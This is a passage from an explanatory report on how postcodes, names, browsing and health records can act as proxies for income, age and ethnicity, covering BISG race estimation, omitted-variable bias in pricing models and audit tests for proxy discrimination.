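Classifications of smaller areas did not always correlate more strongly with income. The Output Area Classification describes smaller areas than the IMD but had a weaker correlation. Its types have no obvious order from poor to rich, while the IMD includes income directly. ACORN combines small areas with data on benefits and house sales. POLAR covers large areas and measures something other than income, so its poor performance is unsurprising.

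The errors also differed between groups. Jerrim found that, among children with the same IMD score, those from ethnic minorities were more likely to be poor than the score implied. So were children in rented homes and those with single parents. A bank that used the IMD to estimate income would therefore tend to overestimate the incomes of its ethnic minority customers, if they resembled these families.

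American areas are larger and match household income less closely. In *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) linked survey records for about 3.5 million adults to figures for their counties and census tracts (the areas that block groups subdivide). They classified households, tracts and counties as above or below the national median income. Using the tract's classification to predict the household's was wrong for 38% of adults, and using the county's was wrong for 42%, compared with about half for random guessing. The correlation between household and tract was 0.232, but splitting incomes into two halves discards information. If incomes followed a bell curve, the correlation before the split would be about 0.36, still well below ACORN's 0.54.

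Two Canadian studies found an even weaker relation, although one of them used small areas. Davis, Banack and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, studied 21,560 people with colorectal cancer. They grouped households into fifths by income, and did the same for dissemination areas, the smallest areas in Canadian census geography. The household's fifth matched its area's fifth for 27% of patients, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In the richest fifth of neighbourhoods, 34% of patients had household incomes in the top fifth and 11% in the bottom fifth. Hanley and Morgan (2008), in *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income*, divided incomes in British Columbia into tenths. The area measure placed 37% of households in the correct tenth or an adjacent one, compared with 28%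 expected by chance.

The studies covered different groups and measured income differently, so their results don't establish that British neighbourhoods are more uniform than Canadian ones. The cancer patients were 66 years old on average, and a retired couple may have a low income but live in an expensive house. Davis and colleagues also ranked neighbourhoods within each city or region, which removed the differences between rich and poor cities. Jerrim studied families who all had a child of the same age and averaged their income over several years, which removed much of the random variation.

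### Age

These studies tested the validity of measures of income and social position, but not how well an area predicts age. In the Canadian data, which address that question only indirectly, patients in the poorest fifth of households were 68.7 years old on average and those in the richest fifth were 62.3. The averages for the poorest and richest neighbourhoods were closer, at 66.9 and 65.4. Ages within each group had a standard deviation of about 12 years, so neighbourhood income was almost no help in predicting a patient's age. Sorting neighbourhoods by their residents' ages would have been a fairer test.

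A more basic reason to expect area codes to predict age poorly is that parents and children usually live at the same address. Even a code for a single household cannot separate a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old. A list of adults only, such as car insurance customers, avoids part of this problem, though a household may still include adult children or grandparents.

Retirement flats and student halls are exceptions because they house people of similar ages, and ACORN uses data on both kinds of building. Mosaic's portraits of its oldest groups probably describe most of the adults in them quite well. But Mosaic's designers also estimated age from residents' first names, so the portraits' accuracy isn't evidence that location alone predicts age.

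### Ethnicity

Members of a household are more likely to share an ethnic group than an age, and in segregated places neighbours often share an ethnic group too. An area code can therefore reveal a lot about a person's ethnicity in some places and almost nothing in others. In County Durham, guessing "white" for every suspect would have been right 97% of the time, so knowing their postcodes could have improved the guesses only slightly.

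Moss and colleagues tested whether people were born abroad, which is related to ethnicity, but did not test ethnicity itself. Of their eight measures, area predicted birth abroad best.

| Characteristic | Correlation with census tract | Correlation with county |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 0.263 | 0.245 |
| Household income above the median | 0.232 | 0.157 |
| Owns home | 0.230 | 0.119 |
| Household below the poverty line | 0.122 | 0.067 |
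| Unemployed | 0.048 | 0.028 |

Moving from tracts to counties hardly weakened the correlation for birth abroad but halved it for home ownership. Immigrants to the United States cluster in whole cities and regions, while owners and renters cluster by neighbourhood. A large unit such as a ZIP code may therefore lose less information about immigration than about home ownership. Unemployment came last partly because only 4% of the workforce was unemployed, and most people had jobs even in areas with high unemployment.

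The results for birth abroad also show that even a good area predictor can mislabel many people. Tracts with an above-median share of immigrants contained 80% of the immigrants in the data, which is high recall, but only about 22% of the adults in those tracts were immigrants.

A lender's file may contain better proxies for race than the ZIP code, the standard American example. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the usual inputs to loan pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

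Where ethnic groups live apart, ethnicity is probably the easiest of the three characteristics to predict from a person's area. Income comes next, and age is the hardest, except in places such as retirement developments. None of these studies compared all three for the same people, so this order is a judgement, and it could easily differ in a town with little segregation and a large university.

### Adding a surname

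Companies usually know their customers' names, which can help distinguish the ethnicity of neighbours who share a postcode. American regulators have used names this way for years. Car lenders in the United States generally may not ask borrowers for their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated it from surname and address to check whether lenders discriminated. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method.

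The method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σₖ [P(k | s) × P(g | k)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, which the Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The sum on the right, over all groups k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

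Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, strictly requires P(g | r, s), such as the share of Black people called Smith who live in a particular block group. Public tables do not give that number, so BISG uses P(g | r), the share of all Black people who live there. This assumes that surname and area are independent within each racial group, so that once an analyst knows someone's race, their surname gives no further information about where they live.

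Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds the first name, f, by multiplying each term by P(f | r), the share of the group with that name:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σₖ [P(k | s) × P(f | k) × P(g | k)]

It also assumes that first names are independent of surname and area within each group.

Cheng and colleagues list the inputs for the surname Smith, the first name Michael and a block group in Nebraska. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas to these inputs.

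| Group | Smith, no area | Group members living in this block group, per million | Smith, with area | Michael Smith, with area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.9% | 89 | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.5% | 0.00006 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.13 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| White | 70.9% | 5.1 | 79.2% | 86.9% |
| Other | 2.2% | 5.0 | 2.4% | 2.0% |

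For American Indian or Alaska Native, the product is 0.009 × 89 = 0.80. For White, it is 0.709 × 5.1 = 3.62. All six products add up to 4.57, and 0.80 divided by 4.57 is 17.5%. Knowing the block group raises the estimated chance that this person is American Indian or Alaska Native almost twentyfold, and nearly rules out that they are Black. Adding "Michael" lowers the American Indian or Alaska Native estimate again, because the name is more common among White people (2.7%) than among American Indians and Alaska Natives (1.5%).

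The best single guess is "White" in every column, so an analyst who records only that guess loses all the information the address added. Keeping the probabilities would preserve it.

Area matters much less for a surname that belongs mainly to one group. People called Lopez are Hispanic in 92.9% of cases, and the estimate rises only to 96.8% for those in a Californian block group that Cheng and colleagues also list. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) notes that Asian surnames often overlap little with other groups' surnames, so surname alone can work well for Asian Americans.

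### When the assumptions fail

The Nebraska calculation uses national figures for the surname, so 17.5% is too high if Smith is rarer among American Indians in this part of Nebraska than among American Indians generally. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of how independence can fail. The census category "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and other origins, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. An Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, so surname and area are not independent within the category. Narrower categories would reduce the problem but would require larger and more detailed name tables.

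One way to relax the assumption is to find out which surnames occur where. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) took this information from state voter registration lists and adjusted the estimates to match it. It also found that ordinary BISG was consistently less accurate for small groups.

Errors in the census tables also affect these predictions. The census misses more people in minority groups than in the majority. Its surname list leaves out any name with fewer than 100 bearers, which excludes many minority surnames (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*).

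A zero in the area table can badly distort the estimate for one person. The figure of 0.00006 per million for Asians and Pacific Islanders in the Nebraska block group is equivalent to far less than one person, so it evidently stands in for a count of zero. If a family moves there with a surname whose bearers are 95% Asian and 2% White, the formula puts their chance of being Asian well below 1%, because the address almost completely outweighs the name. The area figures come from a five-year survey of a sample of households, which could easily have missed the family or been taken before it arrived.

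### Accuracy with names

Combining surname and area usually predicts ethnicity better than using either alone. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) reports that BISG, which combines them, outperformed surname-only and area-only estimates in many datasets, including administrative records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people. According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), earlier researchers improved the estimates further by adding first names, age, gender and political party.

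Cheng and colleagues tested BIFSG on a sample of about a million patients. Its top prediction was correct for 86.4% of them. Predicting "White" for everyone would have been correct about three quarters of the time, since 75.5% of the patients in the study were White. Names and addresses together therefore added about 11 percentage points. Average recall was only 56% when each racial group was given equal weight. The AUROC for American Indians and Alaska Natives was 0.69, about the same as for area alone in the two-area example.

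Florida's voter records, which include race, gave a similar overall result. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% for BISG there, but the method failed to identify 99% of the voters whose race was "Other". An auditor who saw only the overall error rate would miss this. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier validation studies found the method most accurate for White, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people, and less accurate for Black people, American Indians and women. Women taking a husband's surname may partly explain their lower accuracy. McCartan and colleagues show that errors like these often make a disparity look smaller in an audit than it is.

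British analysts also infer ethnicity from names. Onomap, developed at University College London, sorts names by their likely cultural, ethnic and linguistic origin, and Nam Pehchan identifies South Asian names. These methods work well for groups with distinctive names. But many British families of Caribbean descent have surnames that are also common among white British families, so an analyst has to rely mostly on their address. If such a family lives somewhere like area 2, where one resident in eight belongs to the minority, the analyst's best guess will wrongly place them in the majority.

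## When a model can act on an attribute it was never given

Analysts use BISG to estimate ethnicity, whereas a pricing model predicts something else, such as how much a customer will claim. Even if its developers have deleted ethnicity from the data, the model can treat ethnic groups much as it would have with that column present. This can happen only if the remaining inputs indicate people's ethnicity and knowing it improves the prediction.

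### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists redundant encoding among the discriminatory practices its definition of fairness is meant to prevent. A company that discriminates this way replaces an open test for group membership with another test that gives practically the same answer. For example, deleting the sex and sexual interest fields from a Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay. An informal study had already found a way to predict this from the sexual orientation of his male friends.

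Their main example is a classification similar to Mosaic. An advertising network used browsing, location and shopping data to assign each website visitor to one of 66 groups, and the bank Capital One used the group to decide which credit card to show. People in the group "White Picket Fences" were 25 to 44 years old, with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000.

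Dwork and colleagues class redlining, the refusal of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, as a well-known form of redundant encoding. They also list a broader version, in which a company avoids any segment where a group is overrepresented, such as a type in which the group has an index score of 160. A bank that avoids an area because of its residents must know who they are. With months of online activity, however, they warn that the user, the advertising network and the advertisers may all be unaware that the data encode a protected characteristic, and that the encoding can still have a discriminatory effect.

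### How weak signals add up

A model can infer an attribute from many inputs that each reveal little about it. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such clues, which together can indicate someone's sex better than a single visit can.

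Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and 60% of group B but only 40% of group A have some feature, such as visits to a particular website. Guessing "B" for everyone with the feature and "A" for everyone else is right 60% of the time. Now suppose there are n features like this, where n is an odd number, and the analyst guesses "B" for anyone who has more than half of them. The accuracy is:

Accuracy = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

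Here k is the number of features that point to the right group, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With three features, the probability is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%. It rises to about 85% with 25 features and about 98% with 101.

The formula assumes that the features are independent within each group, so knowing that a member of group B has one feature doesn't help predict whether they have another. If all 101 features always occur in the same people, 100 of the features are redundant and accuracy stays at 60%. Real data lie somewhere between these extremes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of features within each group limits accuracy to about 75%, however many features the analyst adds.

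A lender that buys a Mosaic code, local house prices and a deprivation rank for each address has three descriptions of much the same thing, so the second and third may add little. Browsing histories and card payments probably contain more varied information.

The textbook also describes an imaginary start-up that predicts income from people's genomes. DNA contains information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States, so the model would probably do better than chance. Although nobody designed it to estimate ancestry, it would do so because that improves its predictions, and deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

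According to *Classification*, if developers remove a protected attribute that a model uses from a large set of inputs and retrain it, the new model will be essentially equivalent to the old one. That is true when the other inputs almost determine each person's group. When they predict group less well, the claim is too strong, and a short derivation gives the size of the effect.

### When the model's predictions change

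Suppose the outcome, y, follows this equation:

y = α + βx + γs + ε

For the insurer, y is the yearly cost of a customer's claims. The variable x is 1 for an address in a higher-cost postcode and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The starting amount is α. The coefficient β is the extra cost associated with a higher-cost postcode among people of the same group, and γ is the extra cost associated with being in group B among people in the same kind of postcode. The remainder, ε, is due to chance.

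The insurer withholds s from the model. But x is related to s, and a straight line can describe the relation:

s = c + δx + u

The slope δ is the difference in group B's share between dearer and cheaper postcodes, and c is its share in the cheaper ones. The remainder, u, is uncorrelated with x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

y = (α + γc) + (β + γδ)x + (γu + ε)

A regression without s therefore gives x a weight of β + γδ. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It is the part of the weight that stands in for the missing attribute.

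In the earlier example, group B made up one third of customers in cheaper postcodes and three quarters in more expensive ones, so δ is about 0.417. Suppose α is £400 and β is £40, perhaps because more expensive postcodes have more car theft. Suppose also that γ is £120, because members of group B drive further to work and the insurer doesn't record mileage. The model's surcharge for a more expensive postcode is then £40 + £120 × 0.417 = £90, including £50 that arises because postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity.

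If γ were zero, the surcharge would be £40 even if postcodes revealed ethnicity perfectly, and none of it would stand in for ethnicity. Group B would still pay £16 more on average, because 60% of its members live in postcodes with the surcharge, compared with 20% of group A's. If δ were zero, postcode could not stand in for ethnicity, however strongly ethnicity predicted claims. The two terms would cancel if β were −£50. The model would then give postcode no weight, and an auditor who looked only at the weights would conclude that postcode was irrelevant.

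When a model has several inputs, δ is the slope of s on x with the other inputs held fixed. If the model also receives surnames, postcodes may add little information about ethnicity, so most of the stand-in effect would come from surnames. If the insurer then deleted surnames, some of that effect would come from postcodes again.

More flexible models follow the same logic. The best prediction without s is:

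α + βx + γ × P(s = 1 | x)

P(s = 1 | x) is the probability that a person with input x belongs to group B. The insurer's model therefore predicts £400 + £120 × ⅓ = £440 in cheaper postcodes and £440 + £120 × ¾ = £530 in more expensive ones. As the inputs become better predictors of s, this probability approaches 0 or 1 for each person, and the model's predictions approach those of a model that is given s.

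A model can recover most of the effect of a missing attribute by combining many weak signals. If the 60%-and-40% features from before help predict the outcome only by revealing group membership, one feature produces an average difference between the groups' predictions of 4% of γ. With 25 independent features the difference is 56%, and with 101 it is 94%, provided there is enough training data for the model to learn the right weights. The insurer's postcodes achieve 17%, or £20 of the £120. A rich browsing history could therefore nearly replace the missing attribute, but a two-way postcode split alone could not.

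The formula describes the model's output but not how the model computes it. A neural network could produce these prices without any internal pattern that a researcher would recognise as ethnicity.

The substitution also misprices cover for some people. A member of group A in a more expensive postcode has an expected claims cost of £440 but pays £530, because the model treats them partly as a member of group B, while a member of group B in a cheaper postcode has an expected claims cost of £520 but pays £440.

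### Measuring and removing the stand-in effect

Following the derivation, an auditor who knows each customer's ethnicity can test a model by running the regression without s and then with it, and comparing the weights on postcode. In the example, adding s reduces the weight from £90 to £40, and the £50 difference is γδ.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, set out a version of this coefficient-shift test for regulators. They flag a variable if the shift is too large to put down to chance and is more than 10% of the original weight, a threshold they acknowledge is a judgement. The insurer's shift of 56% is above that threshold.

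The test's result depends on whether the regressions predict claims costs or prices. The insurer's shift appears in a regression of claims costs, but outside auditors often have only price quotes, and Huang and Hooker apply the test to prices. In this example, the price is exactly £440, plus a £90 surcharge in some postcodes. A regression of price on postcode and ethnicity would give £90 for postcode and zero for ethnicity, so there would be no shift, even though £50 of the surcharge stands in for ethnicity. A shift appears in price data only when the auditor's regression fails to reproduce the pricing formula, for example because it omits an input that varies with ethnicity. Passing the test on prices is therefore weak evidence that a postcode surcharge is unrelated to ethnicity.

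A shift in claims data also needs care, because it shows only that postcode stands in for something that ethnicity also tracks, which might be mileage. If the insurer recorded mileage and included it in both regressions, both γ and the shift would be zero.

Some definitions of proxy discrimination depend on that distinction. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes one by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, which covers only proxies that predict an outcome because the protected characteristic itself leads to it, directly or through something unmeasured. An insurer that used membership of a support group to detect the gene for Huntington's disease would meet this definition. An employer that judged applicants' qualifications by their vocabulary would not meet it if religious applicants scored lower because education explained both their vocabulary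 and their religious belief. The coefficient-shift test could flag both cases.

Pope and Sydnor (2011) also proposed a remedy in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The company fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other inputs get their proper weights, then sets prices using the attribute's population average for everyone. The insurer would use s = 0.5 for all customers, and charge £460 in cheaper postcodes and £500 in more expensive ones.

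The table compares this with other pricing rules. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a customer's price and their expected claims cost.

| Pricing rule | Cheaper postcode | Dearer postcode | Disparity | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses postcode and ethnicity | £400 (A), £520 (B) | £440 (A), £560 (B) | £136 | £0 |
| Uses postcode, ethnicity withheld | £440 | £530 | £36 | £55 |
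| Pope and Sydnor's method | £460 | £500 | £16 | £60 |
| Uses neither | £476 | £476 | £0 | £70 |

Pope and Sydnor's method removes the stand-in effect and keeps the £40 that goes with postcode itself. In their comparison, it is less accurate than simple unawareness but more accurate than a ban on postcodes. However, the insurer needs a record of ethnicity to fit the model, even though it ignores each customer's own ethnicity afterwards.

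The £16 disparity would not satisfy a regulator that wanted demographic parity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier work by Divol and Gaucher to explain that the most accurate model that achieves parity without being given the attribute "implicitly infers" the attribute. It combines the ordinary prediction for each person with a score for which group they probably belong to. Two customers with the same expected claims could then pay different prices because one of them looks more like a member of group B. Guessing each person's group and correcting for it generally fails to achieve parity.

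### Simple and complex proxies

Weerts and colleagues separate two properties that the word "proxy" often blurs. Proxy capacity is how well a variable can be used to reconstruct the protected characteristic, so it corresponds to "recoverable". Proxy use is how much the variable affects the model's predictions. An auditor can measure use by changing a customer's postcode and requesting another quote. The insurer's price would change by £90, but the auditor could not tell from the new quote that £50 of this stands in for ethnicity.

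Weerts and colleagues look for simple proxies, which are single variables, in the Adult dataset, a common test case in fairness research that covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable for a person's relationship to the householder scores only 0.271 as a proxy for sex. Yet of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are male, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are female. The score is low despite these two almost perfect indicators because it averages over the whole variable, and other categories, such as "not in family", contain large numbers of both sexes.

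A complex proxy is a set of variables that together reveal a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys and later admitted girls too. Once the school has many female graduates, neither attendance nor age is much of a guide to a person's sex on its own. But every former pupil above a certain age is male.

Deleting one part of a complex proxy can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulates an outcome that depends mainly on whether two yes/no variables agree, which they do for 75% of one group and 80% of the other. Each variable on its own differs far more between the groups. Removing one variable and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%, because the model could no longer use the agreement between the variables and relied on the remaining one.

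Searching by hand for proxies that combine several variables is impractical, because a file with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the inputs. This model should be able to represent the same kinds of pattern as the model under audit, since a linear method could miss the combination of school and age. It tests whether the inputs can predict the characteristic, but the auditor still has to establish whether the audited model uses them as a proxy. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson's *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a proxy as a part of the model's behaviour, such as a weighted sum of several inputs, so the definition can cover combinations in which no single input looks suspicious.

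### Testing one input at a time

Companies still tend to review inputs one by one. Nirek Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a standard test for doing so. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as the categories of a job title or ten bands of income. It finds the region where the group's share is highest, and flags the feature if that share is at least:

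T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the strength of evidence the company requires, measured by how many times more common the region is among members of the group than among everyone else. With B = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require a B of about 614 for the smaller group, instead of 19.

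Checking a group's highest share in any region of a feature's values catches cases like "husband" that averages miss. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of 10,000 records but was concentrated in a narrow band of a feature's values. At the strongest setting, the AUROC for predicting membership was only 0.52, although the group's share in one region reached 91%.

The value of B largely determines the result. Group B makes up 75% of the insurer's customers in more expensive postcodes and half of all customers. With B = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the test flags postcode. With B = 19, postcode passes easily. Sharma uses 19 in the simulations and 3 in a test on Californian census data, and leaves the choice to each company. One suggestion is to set B using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. But credit scores differ between demographic groups, so a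 lender that sets B high enough for them to pass will also let through other features that reveal just as much about group membership.

Lenders also face a problem when they test ZIP codes, the most familiar proxy. They would usually have to use BISG estimates of race, and Sharma warns that the method fails when the feature being tested overlaps with the inputs to those estimates, as a ZIP code does.

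The test can also miss complex proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. The 101 weak signals in the earlier example would each pass individually with B = 3, because each is only 1.5 times as common in group B as in group A, but together they identify a person's group 98% of the time. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests comparing whole models by their average "proxy power" instead, but an average could hide a small group that one model identifies very well.

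Sharma proposes adjusting a flagged feature instead of deleting it, using a correction calculated from the model's other inputs. In simulations with highly predictive proxies, the adjusted features passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. The correction relies on information about group membership in those other inputs but doesn't remove it, so a model could still use it.

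### How a postcode differs from a learned feature

A postcode and a pattern inside a neural network are analogous because both can carry the γδ part of a prediction, but they differ in ways a researcher can check.

| Question | Postcode | Learned feature | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined it? | A postal service | Nobody; it formed in training | Look for a definition written before the model existed |
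| Can people inspect it? | Yes, with a map and census tables | Only with access to the model, and its meaning may be unclear | Ask two analysts separately which people it picks out |
| Do neighbours share it? | Yes | Not necessarily | Compare its values within one postcode |
| What was it optimised for? | Delivering mail | Reducing the model's prediction errors | Retrain the model on a different outcome |
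| Is it stable? | The code seldom changes, but residents do | It may change whenever developers retrain the model | Retrain on the same data from a different random start |
| Can developers remove it? | Yes, by deleting a column | Only after finding it, and other patterns may replace it | Try again to predict the group, and compare decisions |

Geodemographic types such as Mosaic's fall between the two columns, because analysts define and name them but partly tune them to an outcome.

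Everyone in a postcode has the same code, so a model that has only the postcode cannot distinguish between neighbours. This limits how accurately it can guess a person's ethnicity. A learned feature can combine the postcode with names and purchases to distinguish a member of group B from their neighbours, so it could predict ethnicity much more accurately than any postcode does.

A postal service draws up its codes without regard to insurance claims, so the correlation between postcodes and ethnicity doesn't depend on whether ethnicity helps to predict claims. Training, however, favours patterns that reduce error. If group membership helps to predict the outcome, a substitute for it can reduce error, but if γ is zero, training doesn't favour a substitute for that reason. A researcher could retrain the same network on an outcome unrelated to group membership and see whether the pattern weakens.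 If it stays just as strong, it probably formed for some other reason, such as to summarise where people live.

Removal is harder than the table suggests, even for postcodes, because other inputs can still act as proxies after the postcode column is deleted. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, describes removing every possible proxy as usually impractical, partly because developers cannot always anticipate which combinations of inputs a model will use. If the proxy is a feature the model has learned, they also need to know what to change in the input. Weerts and colleagues contrast deleting the word "women's" from a CV to see whether the score rises with testing whether a model uses skin colour in photographs. The second test would require pictures that differ only in skin colour, and a map of the pixels that most affect the prediction cannot show whether the model is responding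 to skin colour or to another aspect of the face.

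## Experiments on recovering protected attributes from other data

To test whether a model's inputs reveal a protected characteristic, researchers take a dataset that records the characteristic, train a classifier to predict it from the other columns, and test the classifier on people who weren't in the training data. A high score shows that the characteristic is recoverable, but a low score is harder to interpret because a better classifier or more training data might have succeeded.

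The result also depends on what information the classifier already has. Health records might reveal a lot about a patient's race to someone with no other information, but almost nothing new to someone who already has the patient's name and address.

### A thousand health features

Cheng and colleagues measured how much health records help to predict race or ethnicity beyond what names and addresses provide. They used the American Family Cohort, which holds the electronic records of more than 7.7 million primary care patients. They analysed the 5,178,620 patients who met their conditions, which included having a surname and a self-reported race or ethnicity on file. They trained random forests on 80% of these patients and tested them on the rest, about a million people.

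The simplest forest had 21 features, based on the probabilities that BIFSG uses to estimate race from names and area. Cheng and colleagues then added the rest of the record in five stages:

- age, gender, marital status and state of residence (62 features)
- tobacco use and preferred language (12)
- insurance and the number of visits each year (32)
- allergies, immunisations and vital signs such as blood pressure (48)
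- diagnoses and medical procedures (1,057).

The largest forest, with all 1,232 features, identified the race of 89.2% of patients. The forest with only names and area identified 88.1%, so the other 1,211 features reduced the number of errors by about 9%.

Changing the method improved accuracy more than adding data did. A random forest with the same inputs as BIFSG gained 1.7 percentage points over the formula's 86.4%, while the whole health record added 1.1. The forest learned from about four million patients whose race was on file, whereas BIFSG relies on published tables. Training alone doesn't explain the gain, because a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs, had the same training data and was right only 85.6% of the time. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the forest did better mainly because it could represent relationships that don't follow a straight line.

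### Scoring predictions for small groups

Three quarters of the patients were White, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on other groups. AUROC can also be misleading when a group is small. Cheng and colleagues therefore relied mainly on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

To calculate it, an analyst ranks everyone by their estimated chance of belonging to a group and works down the list. On reaching each member, the analyst notes the precision among the people up to that point. AUPRC is the average of these figures:

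AUPRC = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (i ÷ rᵢ)

Here M is the number of members and rᵢ is the position of the i-th member in the list. If a list of ten people has members in first and fourth place, the AUPRC is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The AUROC is 0.875, because members rank above non-members in 14 of the 16 possible pairs.

With ten times as many non-members, spread through the list in the same proportions, the two members come first and 22nd. The AUROC is still 0.875, but the AUPRC falls to (1/1 + 2/22) ÷ 2 = 0.55, because an analyst looking for both members now has to go through 20 non-members as well.

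A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one scores about the group's share of the population. An AUPRC of 0.2 is therefore no better than guessing for a group that makes up a fifth of the population, but far better than guessing for one that makes up half a per cent.

Cheng and colleagues averaged the scores in two ways. Micro AUPRC weights every patient equally, so White patients dominate it. It rose from 0.933 with names and area to 0.944 with every feature. Macro AUPRC weights each of the six racial groups equally, and it rose from 0.585 to 0.621. The table shows why the macro figures are so much lower.

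| Group | Share of patients | AUROC, all features | AUPRC, names and area | AUPRC, all features | Recall, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 96.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 0.962 | 0.853 | 0.891 | 83.4% |
| Black | 9.0% | 0.931 | 0.629 | 0.681 | 44.2% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 0.964 | 0.785 | 0.806 | 72.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.124 | 0.198 | 7.3% |
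| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 0.817 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 7.4% |

The forest's AUROC was almost the same for Black and White patients, but it correctly labelled 97% of White patients and only 44% of Black patients. Its AUROC for American Indians and Alaska Natives was also fairly high, at 0.839, but it identified only about 355 of the roughly 4,900 in the test data.

AUROC can improve while a classifier finds fewer members of a group. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the BIFSG formula with a forest, the AUROC for American Indians and Alaska Natives rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but recall fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. The forest ranked patients better, and its labels were right 75% of the time instead of 24%, but it applied the label to far fewer people. An analyst who kept only the labels would therefore miss more of the group, and would need the estimated probabilities to benefit from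 the better ranking.

Merging groups can also hide a model's failure on one of them. In the experiments that combined Asian patients with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, as BIFSG's name tables do, the forest's AUPRC for the combined group was 0.759. Most people in that group are Asian, so the score doesn't show how badly the forest did for Pacific Islanders.

### Why the extra features added so little

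The textbook argument about weak signals requires features that are independent within each group, and health features are not. Diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure often occur in the same people, so a record of all three is much less informative than three independent features would be.

The individual clues were also limited. Diabetes was common among both Black patients (19%) and White patients (13%), so a diagnosis is weak evidence of race. Sickle cell disorders were about 22 times as common among Black patients as among White patients, but fewer than 1% of Black patients had one, so the diagnosis could identify very few people.

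Gaps in the records also made recovery harder. Preferred language should be a strong clue to ethnicity, but it was recorded for only about 15% of patients. Spanish alone was recorded for 0.18%, although 12.6% of patients were Hispanic. Cheng and colleagues also used only 1,000 of the more than 68,000 available diagnosis codes, partly to keep the computation manageable. A hospital with fuller records and a more powerful model might recover more.

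Much of the predictive performance also came from names and addresses. When Cheng and colleagues removed the name and area probabilities and trained new forests on everything else, performance improved with each added set of features and approached that of names and area, but never reached it. These forests still had each patient's state, so they retained some information about location.

Health features added little accuracy partly because they repeat what names and addresses already reveal about race, so the small gain is less reassuring than it seems. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison is most useful to an auditor who has names and addresses and is deciding whether to collect health data as well. A hospital's model for predicting illness would probably not receive names, so the experiment without names is more relevant to it. That experiment recovered a good deal of information about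 race.

### Mortgage applications

The Boston mortgage study is less clear than Cheng and colleagues imply when they cite it as showing that lending data predicted race better than ZIP codes. The study, Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022), used about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, with around 40 variables on each loan and applicant. One classifier predicted whether an applicant was Black from these variables, and another did so from ZIP code areas alone.

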